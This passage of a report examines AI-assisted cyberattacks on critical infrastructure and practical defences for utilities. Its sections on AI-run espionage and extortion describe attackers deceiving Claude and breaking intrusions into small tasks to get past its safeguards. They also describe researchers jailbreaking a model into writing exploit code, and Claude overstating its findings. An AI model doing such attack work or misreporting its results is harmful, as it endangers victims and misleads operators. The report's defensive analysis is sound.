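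The £1.9 billion is an estimate from October 2025, when the centre did not expect a full recovery until January. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* gives the centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It also quotes analysts who put losses at about £50 million a week, which comes to £250 million over five weeks. The £250 million probably covers the carmaker alone, in which case other businesses bore most of the cost. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help keep the suppliers in business.

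Colonial's stoppage was much shorter but caused more immediate trouble for the public, because petrol stations hold only a few days' fuel, while people can wait five weeks for a new car. The danger from an attack on a large firm therefore depends heavily on what the firm supplies and how much of it customers have in store. In both cases the company itself stopped the physical work, so the attackers didn't need to know how pumps or assembly lines operate.

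### NotPetya and the accounting program

In June 2017 attackers spread a destructive program called NotPetya by taking over the update system of a small Ukrainian company whose accounting software was widely used for filing taxes. Customers' computers installed NotPetya as a trusted update. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's GRU.

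Once inside a company, NotPetya spread by using an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier and by reusing passwords collected from infected computers. A single unpatched machine could therefore endanger patched ones. The exploit had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the attackers avoided the high cost of developing it. AI now offers a similar saving to attackers without a leaked exploit.

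The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried almost a fifth of the world's container trade, was among the worst affected. The journalist Andy Greenberg traced its infection to one computer in Odesa that ran the accounting program. Port terminals in several countries stopped working, and staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

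Maersk spent almost nothing on that accounting program compared with its main IT systems, and a manager listing the company's most important suppliers would probably not have included the program's maker. But the maker could install software on a computer inside Maersk's network, and the network's defenses were too weak to contain the attack that followed.

### Espionage and extortion run by AI

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Maschmeyer later cited as evidence of AI's limits. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work and divided each intrusion into small tasks. Human operators chose the targets and approved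 the main decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator reviewed the result in two to ten minutes.

Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work is hard to interpret. It is based on the speed and pattern of requests, and "tactical work" has no standard measure. People also had to build the system that directed Claude, and counting that labour might give a much lower share. Several security researchers complained at the time that Anthropic had named no victims and published no technical evidence. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and benefits from a reputation for catching misuse, though it also had to admit that attackers had got past its safeguards.

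Claude made the campaign less effective by overstating its findings. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Claude wrote exploits for flaws it found in the targets' systems, but the campaign relied mostly on freely available tools, and the intruders used stolen credentials to get further once they were inside. Anthropic attributed the campaign's strength to coordinating ordinary tools.

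A few months earlier, a criminal had used Claude for extortion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes thefts of data that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and a defence contractor. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files. Claude studied the stolen financial records, worked out how much to demand and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

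Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had predicted something close to this that May, when they argued that AI would let criminals tailor their demands. But Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid, so the case is better evidence that AI saves criminals labour than that it raises their profits. The criminal found weakly protected remote access and collected passwords, and Anthropic doesn't mention a zero-day.

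Anthropic's later cases mostly follow the same pattern. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes several intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to release it. Most of these began with compromised credentials. In one case the intruders went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic argues that commentators pay too much attention to AI-written exploits, and that the greater risk comes from attackers working faster and more widely at every stage.

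The exception is a Chinese-speaking group that kept Claude searching for flaws around the clock. One search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Many of these may have been false alarms, but in its own laboratory the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of the operators were students, one of whom had interned at a security company, and they worked with others. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the operation as the work of two Chinese undergraduates, which makes it sound more amateurish than it was.

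These cases probably understate what attackers can now do, because none of the intrusions involved Anthropic's most capable models and Anthropic can't see what attackers do with models they have downloaded. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and says they aren't typical, so the cases can't show how common AI-run attacks are or how many fail.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers had prepared for five months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the systems that hold customers' money.

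In September the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and held several rounds of interviews for a post at a company that didn't exist. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of two more developers' machines. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start moving the money.

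The first withdrawals took four minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), but transfers went on for nearly four hours. While the theft was under way, Binance had to devise new procedures to cancel the attackers' permissions. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. The remaining $3.45 billion is well above the $2.02 billion that CSIS estimated for one set of North Korean thefts in 2025. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes the FBI's statement that North Korea was responsible, which North Korea denies.

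Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, doubts that the case shows much about attackers' use of AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the new element was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI." Segal considers the rest of the attack conventional and says none of it required a model. Cybore sells a product for spotting suspicious behaviour on video calls, so it gains if companies worry about fake interviews, but the published timeline supports Segal's reading. The attacker relied almost entirely on deception and stolen credentials, and Binance has not reported a zero-day.

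Attackers can use a model even when they do not need one, for example to write convincing messages, and a victim would rarely be able to tell. Press accounts of Binance's investigation give little detail about what the internal AI tool did, so it is unclear whether the attackers could have succeeded without it. Most public information comes from Binance itself, which has lost billions and so has some reason to emphasise its attackers' patience and skill.

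An internal AI tool is useful to staff because the company has given it access to many systems, and that access can make it useful to an intruder too. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) treats this as a separate risk from attackers' own use of AI. Companies are adding such tools quickly, and large firms have the most systems to connect them to.

### Whether wealth protects a large firm

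A rich company can search its software with the same models that attackers use, and can often do so earlier. Cloudflare and Mozilla found hundreds of flaws this way through Project Glasswing. Murphy and Stone call companies that invest heavily in security "leading-edge organizations", in contrast to trailing-edge ones. They cite Google, which used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program and got it fixed before the faulty version was released. Fixing such flaws protects everyone who uses the software, including utilities that could not have paid for the search.

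Koch points out that large firms have better tools than small companies but also more user accounts, suppliers, cloud services and stores of data to defend. Koch's paper brings together other people's evidence and doesn't measure whether the better tools outweigh the greater exposure.

A large firm can patch far more thoroughly than a small utility and still have more vulnerable systems. Suppose the firm has 5,000 systems with a serious flaw and promptly patches 99 per cent of them, while the utility has 40 and patches half. The firm still has 50 vulnerable systems, and the utility has 20. An intruder may need only one, like the old application that Equifax missed. The large firm's main advantage may come after a break-in, because it can afford staff who watch for intruders and separate its important systems from the rest.

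AI probably helps large firms most with software they write themselves, because they can search all of it for flaws and install the fixes without waiting for anyone else. It helps less when an engineer trusts a fake recruiter or an employee reuses a password. Binance had enough money and expertise to catch the first infection, and says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but it still lost $6.3 billion to one that got through. Attackers will also spend months trying to break into a company that holds billions, so better security at such a firm may mainly change how they get in.

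Murphy and Stone add that companies rarely have to pay for the harm a breach does to other people, which gives them less reason to prevent it. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers and Colonial's customers had no say in how those companies protected their networks. Small suppliers can suffer the most. Koch cites a survey by the EU's cyber security agency in which 57 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses said a serious cyber incident would probably put them out of business.

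### Suppliers with connections into utilities

Utilities depend on several kinds of outside company, and a breach at one of these companies can endanger all its customers. Equipment makers send software updates and sometimes connect remotely to diagnose faults. *Integrators* design and program the control systems in a particular plant, and often keep its drawings and a way to log in for later maintenance. *Managed service providers* run computer systems for many customers from one place, and small utilities with few technical staff may depend on them almost entirely. These arrangements save money and can improve security, since a good provider patches faster than a town waterworks with one part-time technician.

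In July 2021, criminals attacked users of remote-management software from the American company Kaseya. They exploited a flaw that had no fix yet, so a new exploit did matter in this case. Many of Kaseya's direct customers were managed service providers, and the ransomware spread through them to as many as 1,500 other businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close most of its 800 or so shops because the tills stopped working. The company that looked after the tills used Kaseya's software, though Coop itself was not a Kaseya customer.

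An attack on a supplier can also affect energy companies that the attacker never meant to hit. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. Western governments blamed Russia and said the target was Ukrainian military communications.

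An attacker who reaches many customers through one supplier may harm only a few of them. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it, including many electricity companies. The US government found that the spies had broken further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They had good reasons to be selective, since every extra intrusion risked exposing the operation, but labour must also have limited them. If a specialist needed one day (an invented figure) to assess each network, assessing all 18,000 would take one person about 80 working years.

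AI could remove much of that limit, and some criminals have already used it to exploit access gained through suppliers. In one of Anthropic's cases from 2026, ShinyHunters affiliates broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker took data from thousands of customers of a single supplier.

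These were thefts of office data, and reaching a plant's controllers from a supplier's cloud service would take further steps, which network segmentation may block. In the Anthropic case that comes closest to physical equipment, criminals broke into an energy company and claimed they could change the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't say that they did so. Chargers of this kind let one company's office systems affect equipment in thousands of homes.

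Plant owners may likewise not know what their contractors have connected, as happened at Davis-Besse. An integrator may install a remote link during construction and leave it in place when the job ends. The link may be missing from the owner's equipment list because nobody at the utility bought it as a separate item. The integrator may also rely on a remote-access service run by another company, which has no contract with the utility and no reason to tell it about a breach.

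## What operators can do

Most of the defences available to operators predate AI-written exploits, and most of them still work. On 30 November 2026 CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, warned of numerous incidents involving AI-driven attack tools. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), these tools let intruders attack more organisations and try more ways in, but the techniques and kinds of flaw are the same as before. Operators therefore mostly need to apply familiar defences more thoroughly. The most valuable measures work even when nobody knows about the flaw.

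Two official documents cover most of what operators can do. The August advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, which warned about AI-written scripts, cites the second, *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA, FBI, EPA and DOE. *Primary Mitigations* recommends taking equipment off the internet, replacing default passwords, securing remote access, separating office networks from plant networks, and keeping the ability to run the plant by hand.

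### Listing the equipment and taking it off the internet

An inventory lists a plant's devices, the software on each and what each connects to. It does not stop attacks by itself, but the other defences depend on it because operators cannot protect a controller they have forgotten. The August advisory also recommends listing the computers that can reprogram controllers and checking the controllers' software against a trusted copy, which may reveal a change an intruder has already made.

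Compiling an inventory of a plant's devices mainly takes staff time. An automatic scan would be quicker but might crash old devices, so staff may have to monitor existing traffic or inspect the equipment in person. The inventory goes out of date whenever a contractor adds a modem, and it rarely shows which common software components a maker has built into its product. It doesn't protect against an unknown flaw, but once somebody publishes the flaw, the owner can use the inventory to tell quickly whether the plant is affected.

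Removing controllers from the internet probably gives the most protection for the money. An attacker who can't reach a device can't use any of its flaws, known or unknown. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) cites a count of 134,000 industrial systems exposed to the internet. The count doesn't show how many control anything important, but it shows how common the mistake is. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy with an interest in such work, argues that exposure is the one part of the problem an owner fully controls. Owners can't decide how fast attackers work or when a maker will publish a fix.

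Taking a device off the public internet makes remote work less convenient. A technician who used to check tank levels from home over an open connection now needs a safer way to connect. The measure fails if somebody reconnects the device without telling anyone, and it doesn't stop an intruder who gets in through the office network.

### Remote access

Contractors and on-call staff often need to connect from outside. The joint guidance recommends giving them a private connection and phishing-resistant authentication. A fake login page can collect an ordinary one-time code along with the password, but a hardware key responds only to the genuine site. Google introduced such keys in about 2010 and has reported no successful phishing of an employee's login since, according to *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026).

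Security keys are cheap, but many old controllers don't support them. A utility can work around this by sending all remote users through one gateway that checks their keys before granting access. The guidance also recommends limiting each user to the equipment they work on and disabling dormant accounts, since Colonial Pipeline's attackers got in through one.

Strong authentication fails if an intruder takes over an engineer's computer after the engineer has logged in. It may also fail if the gateway has an unknown flaw. The criminal zero-day that Google reported in May, for example, relied on a flaw in two-factor authentication. But a gateway is ordinary IT equipment, so its owner can patch it promptly and much more easily than 50 controllers.

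### Separating the plant from the office

Segmentation limits what an intruder can reach from a hijacked office computer. The August advisory recommends putting an intermediate network between the office and plant networks. The plant sends its readings there and the office retrieves them, so the two never connect directly. Where the office only needs to receive data, the owner can install a one-way link, like the send-only connections at nuclear plants.

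This costs more than the earlier measures. The owner has to buy equipment, work out which connections the plant needs and probably schedule a stoppage. A one-way link also prevents remote repairs through that connection.

Separation usually fails because of people. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (2026), Martin Lee of the network equipment company Cisco describes how staff or contractors add temporary connections to move data or fix a fault, and how these connections then become semi-permanent. Even one-way hardware doesn't help if somebody has run another cable around it. Owners should therefore keep checking for new connections instead of assuming that the original design still holds.

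Segmentation helps protect a controller with an unknown flaw because it keeps most computers from reaching it. A firewall between network zones is software and may have flaws of its own, whereas a hardware one-way link has no return path for an exploit to open. In Booz Allen's laboratory factory, segmentation slowed the AI models, but they often found a way around it. At a real plant, the delay is useful only if somebody notices the intruder in time.

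Provos, who has studied software flaws for thirty years, also recommends blocking all outgoing connections from important systems except those on an approved list, since an intruder usually has to fetch more tools from outside. He would also let computers run only approved programs, which should suit a plant, where computers may run the same few programs for years. Provos estimates that these two controls and hardware keys would have impeded, though not necessarily prevented, about 65 per cent of the breaches in a set of public disclosures. None of the three controls requires anyone to know about the flaw in advance.

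### Noticing unusual commands

A plant's network is much more predictable than an office's. The same controllers exchange the same kinds of message every day, and engineers rarely change the controllers' programs. The August advisory recommends looking for commands from a computer that engineers don't use, and for changes made outside planned maintenance or without a matching work order. These signs don't depend on which flaw the intruder used, so monitoring can catch a zero-day attack. It is much less effective against someone who sends ordinary commands from an engineer's computer during working hours.

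In the 2025 SANS Institute survey, only 12.6 per cent of respondents could see every stage of an attack, and the largest gaps were near the controllers. Operators often have time to notice an intrusion, though. Dragos reports that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside operational technology (OT) environments.

AI-driven intruders have also been easy to spot so far, at least for organisations that keep logs. Ampyx Cyber cites a Google investigation in which an AI agent tested 27 permissions in 23 seconds, and another in which an agent's failed attempts produced 240 log entries. The NCSC expects such attacks to become harder to detect.

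A monitoring system takes up staff time for as long as it runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant records 20,000 commands a day and its system wrongly flags one in 1,000. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the 20 false alarms take more than three hours a day. A large power company can employ someone to check them, but at a small utility the alarms may go unread, including any that are about real attacks.

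### Making the worst outcome physically impossible

The Idaho National Laboratory in the United States developed *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*, which starts by assuming that a capable attacker will get in. Engineers first list the few outcomes the owner could not accept. For each one, they trace which equipment and human actions could bring it about, and where an attacker would need to be to cause it. They then change the plant so that the outcome can't happen. If that is impractical, they add a barrier that doesn't depend on the same software.

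For our water plant, one unacceptable outcome is a dangerous dose of chlorine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plant normally adds one gram of chlorine to each cubic metre of water and stores 1,000 cubic metres. If the dosing pump draws directly on a month's supply, only software and the safety system limit how much it can add. An engineer could put a small tank between the supply and the pump, and staff could refill the tank by hand each day. If the tank holds three kilograms, emptying it into the stored water would add three grams per cubic metre once mixed, bringing the total to four grams, below the World Health Organization's guideline value of five.

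No exploit can make the tank hold more, so its fixed capacity protects just as well against unknown flaws as known ones. It also guards against a faulty sensor or a tired operator. Valves geared to close only slowly work on the same principle, because they prevent a sudden command from bursting a pipe.

Physical limits also have drawbacks. Staff have to refill the tank every day, and if they forget, the town gets under-treated water. A relief valve can seize if nobody tests it, and a later engineer may fit a bigger tank without knowing why the old one was small. Such changes are cheap during a plant's design but can be expensive afterwards, so they make most sense for a few of the worst outcomes. They also don't keep the water flowing, since an attacker could still switch off the pump. The method can't protect against an outcome the engineers failed to imagine.

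### Backups, spares and running by hand

Preparation seems to do more to limit the damage from attacks than to prevent them. The SANS Institute found that regulated industrial sites had incidents about as often as other sites but almost 50 per cent fewer financial and safety impacts. This is only a correlation, and regulated sites may also be larger and richer.

A useful backup includes the controllers' programs and settings, and the software staff need to reload them. At least one copy should be offline, where an intruder can't delete it. Backups of this kind ended the stoppage at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. Storage is cheap, and most of the cost is in testing. The owner can't know whether a backup works until somebody has restored a controller from it. Backups help whatever flaw the attacker used, but the restored system still has that flaw, so staff must also fix it or block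 access to it.

An attacker can destroy a controller, as Claude did in Forescout's experiment, and the operator then needs a spare to load the backup onto. Neighbouring utilities could share a stock of old controllers that are hard to find. This works well for ordinary breakdowns, but two shared spares would leave eight utilities waiting if an attack destroyed a controller at each of ten utilities on the same day.

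Manual operation keeps the service going while the computers are down, whichever flaw the attacker used. Staffing may limit it. If running a plant by hand takes two people at all times, it needs 336 hours of work a week, and five operators on 40-hour weeks supply only 200. This may help explain why so few organisations told SANS they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Operators' skills also fade, so the joint guidance recommends routinely testing manual operation, along with backups, standby systems, fail-safes and the ability to run the plant in isolation.

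An owner who has practised disconnecting the office network, and knows that the plant keeps running without it, may not have to shut everything down as Colonial Pipeline did.

### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Unlike these defences, patching deals with one flaw at a time and can't start until somebody has found the flaw and written a fix. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

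Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck's November review counted 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers, in addition to the 217 listed as fixed on Anthropic's public ledger. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of these flaws. In the eight weeks before the review, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

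The ledger probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count of 629 fixes for the same date, about 12 per cent of the flaws reported. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes the same mismatch in the September figures, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. More than half of the 4,866 were added to the ledger's list of reported flaws after that, which left many maintainers little time to respond. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those flaws may not be real.

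Even on the more favourable figures, the backlog is large. Maintainers fixed 208 flaws in about eight weeks. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take more than three years, even if nobody reported another. The rate could improve, but software makers' security teams tell VulnCheck that reports are overwhelming them.

Most of these flaws will never matter to a particular plant, but it is hard for the owner to tell which few are dangerous. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Claude also tends to overrate severity. In Garrity's September comparison, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

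### Why the gap is wider in a plant

The flaws on Anthropic's ledger are in open-source software, but Martin Lee warns that even specialised industrial systems almost certainly contain common software components. After a component's maintainers fix a flaw, the equipment maker has to put the new version into its own product, test it and publish an update. The plant's owner then has to test that update and wait for a planned stoppage to install it. Anthropic's count of fixed flaws covers only the maintainers' fixes.

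A public exploit can appear before a plant's next stoppage allows it to install the fix. In 2025 the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit was 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. If a plant could install updates only twice a year and fixes arrived evenly through the year, about 87 per cent of them would wait longer than 24 days. Faster patching can shrink this gap but not close it, and the surge in new fixes tends to widen it. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual.

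Dragos' *Launched* found that 25 per cent of OT advisories in 2025 offered no patch or other remedy. But Dragos judged that only 3 per cent of the flaws needed immediate action, while 71 per cent could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protective measures, and 27 per cent weren't worth fixing. Dragos sells this kind of advice, and its judgements date from before exploits became so cheap. Still, sorting flaws this way makes the task manageable. A flaw in the remote-access gateway should come first, while one in a controller that only two computers can reach can usually wait.

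If an owner can't patch a device, the best option may be to remove or replace it, which CISA recommends considering. Otherwise the owner can restrict which computers may communicate with it. Martin Lee notes that OT equipment often needs to communicate with only a few other machines, so a strict list of permitted connections is practical.

He also recommends *virtual patching*, which means putting a firewall in front of the device to block attempts to exploit a flaw. Cisco sells such firewalls. They are useful for known flaws, but they can't block an attack until somebody knows what it looks like. The August advisory warns that AI helps attackers adapt to defensive measures, so a filter that detects one version of an exploit may miss the next. A short list of permitted connections works better because it also keeps out exploits that nobody has seen.

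### AI tools for defenders

The strongest evidence for defensive AI is in code review, and Provos puts the cost of one review at tens to low hundreds of dollars. Utilities usually can't run these reviews themselves because they don't have the source code, but they can ask equipment makers whether they run them and how quickly they fix the flaws they find.

Results for industrial products are scarce. Lavender writes in *Dragos Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure* that Dragos is searching its own software with Mythos Preview and will share what it learns, but the announcement includes no findings.

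AI is less dependable at writing fixes. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by having them patch six serious flaws under a range of conditions. A patch passed only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. Few did. Some closed only part of the flaw, and others subtly altered what the program did. Six flaws are a small sample and newer models may do better, but plant owners fear this kind of unnoticed change in behaviour. AI-written fixes for controllers will need at least as much testing as human ones.

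Amazon Web Services says that AI cut the time its engineers spend analysing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes, Larson (2026) reports in POWER magazine. This is a cloud company's own figure for its own IT systems, and it measures speed, not how many attacks the AI missed. A utility with patchy records from old controllers shouldn't expect a fiftyfold gain.

AI could also help operators inventory a plant's devices by matching network traffic, purchase records and old drawings. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites experts who think AI gives defenders abilities they never had before. That is plausible, but expert opinion can't replace a test of how many devices a tool finds and how many it misses.

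Letting an AI agent act on live equipment is much riskier than letting it read records. *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* (Sivesind, 2025) describes the principles for using AI in OT that American and Australian agencies and other partners published in December 2025. Rob Demain, who runs the British security company e2e-assure, warns in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that models may become less accurate as conditions change and may take unsafe control actions. He also worries that staff will let an AI recommendation override a manual check.

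Even a low error rate may be too high in a plant. An agent that takes 200 actions a day and gets 99.9 per cent of them right (invented figures) makes a mistake about every five days. The kind of mistake that might block an email in an office could stop a pump in a plant. An intruder who takes over the agent also gains whatever access it has.

But waiting for a person is also risky, because an AI intruder may need only minutes, as in Booz Allen's fastest run. A sensible compromise is to let the agent read a copy of the plant's data and propose changes for an engineer to approve. The most it could do without approval is cut the link between the office and the plant. A false alarm will do little harm if staff have tested running the plant without that link.

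### A small water utility with little money

Small utilities have asked CISA (2023) how they can make progress with limited budgets, staff and expertise. A hypothetical water utility serving 8,000 people has five operators, an IT contractor who comes in one day a week, and $25,000 to spend on security this year. Like much of its sector, it relies on old OT, which WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) counts as a notable risk for water companies now that AI can search such software for flaws. The utility can't afford every defence at once, so it should start with cheap measures that don't require staff to monitor systems overnight.

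1. The operators and the contractor walk round every site, list the controllers and trace each connection to the outside. They also ask the companies that installed the equipment what they left behind. Any controller that is open to the internet comes off it the same day. This goes first because it costs a few days' work and blocks the easiest attacks, including those that use unknown flaws.

2. They replace default and shared passwords, close old accounts and send all remaining remote access through one gateway with hardware keys. This comes second because the first step has just shown who connects and why. Those people will need a safe way in, or somebody will soon plug the old modem back in. The contractor patches the gateway promptly, since it now faces the internet on behalf of everything else.

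3. They copy every controller's program and settings to a drive that stays offline, buy a spare for the most important controller and load the copy onto it. This checks the backup and the spare together without touching the live plant. It comes before any monitoring system because the utility has nobody to answer alarms at night, and so has to be able to recover from an attack it didn't see.

4. On a quiet day they unplug the link between office and plant and run the pumps and dosing by hand for a shift. They wait until now because a mistake during the exercise is less serious once they have a working backup. The exercise will show which valves have seized and which tasks only one person knows how to do. It may also show that the plant doesn't need the office link at all, in which case they can leave it unplugged and get segmentation for nothing.

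5. They pay an engineer to review the worst physical outcomes, starting with a chlorine overdose, and to fit a limit such as the small tank. This comes fifth only because it takes design work and perhaps a regulator's approval, and the existing safety system gives some protection in the meantime. If the walk in the first step shows that one wrong command could poison the town, it should come first.

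A proper intermediate network and continuous monitoring can wait for next year's budget or outside help. Until then, an operator can spend ten minutes each week comparing the controllers' programs with the offline copies. This could reveal a change made days earlier, while there is still time to undo it, though it won't detect an intruder as the change is being made.

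## What AI developers and governments can do

A town waterworks can take its controllers off the internet, but it can't rewrite their software or decide who gets to use a powerful AI model. In 2026 the main AI developers responded to the danger by giving defenders first access to their strongest models. Governments offered utilities some help and already had security laws in place, most of which predate these models.

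### Early access for defenders

Other developers, and eventually attackers, will have models as good at exploiting flaws as today's best. If defenders get such a model some months before attackers do, they can use that time to find and fix many flaws.

Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to do this. Its launch partners in April 2026 included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. None of the named partners was a power or water company.

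On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, this time including some from the power and water industries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic didn't say how many of them run power or water systems, and ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that the company didn't name the partners or their countries.

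Many of the new partners supplied software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A manufacturer of popular controllers might meet that standard, but a waterworks with 8,000 customers could not. Choosing partners this way makes sense because one fix from a manufacturer can protect thousands of plants, but a small utility benefits only after installing it.

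Industrial equipment may also have received less attention than office software. Moreno Carullo founded Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial control systems. He complained that these systems were "missing from the picture", as Willing (2026) reports in *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. The company joined Glasswing in July to look for flaws in them.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals, creating three levels of access. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that infrastructure operators of any size, including municipal utilities, can apply for the lowest level and should hear back within days. The highest level is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet those applicants, according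 to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced a limited preview of a specialised model for people who defend critical infrastructure. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers in November.

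In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help essential services around the world, compared with the $100 million in free use that Anthropic offered at Glasswing's launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), the $1 billion consists of subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, so utilities can't spend it on firewalls or night-shift staff.

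### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

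The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

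Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the controls kept very little from attackers. The evidence comes from the company that wanted the controls lifted, but anyone with access to the other models could have repeated the test.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra safeguard. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

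Export controls make the most sense for a model that is far ahead of anything available abroad, because they can give defenders some time. They don't restrict capable models that foreign companies develop and release. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that came close to Mythos Preview, appeared less than two months after the government lifted the controls.

Foreign defenders also learned from the controls how suddenly they could lose a tool. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so those partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

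### What a head start is worth

Glasswing gave defenders about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The benefit depends on how many flaws they closed in that time, which is roughly

share closed = share found × share of those fixed × share of fixes installed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders find 80 per cent of the dangerous flaws in some industrial equipment, the makers fix half of those, and plant owners install 10 per cent of the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. Only 4 per cent of the flaws are patched in time. A model that found every flaw would raise this to 5 per cent. If owners instead installed half of the fixes, it would rise to 20 per cent.

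Four months is a short time for a plant. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, the chance that the shutdown falls within any given four months is only one in three, and the fix has to be ready before the shutdown.

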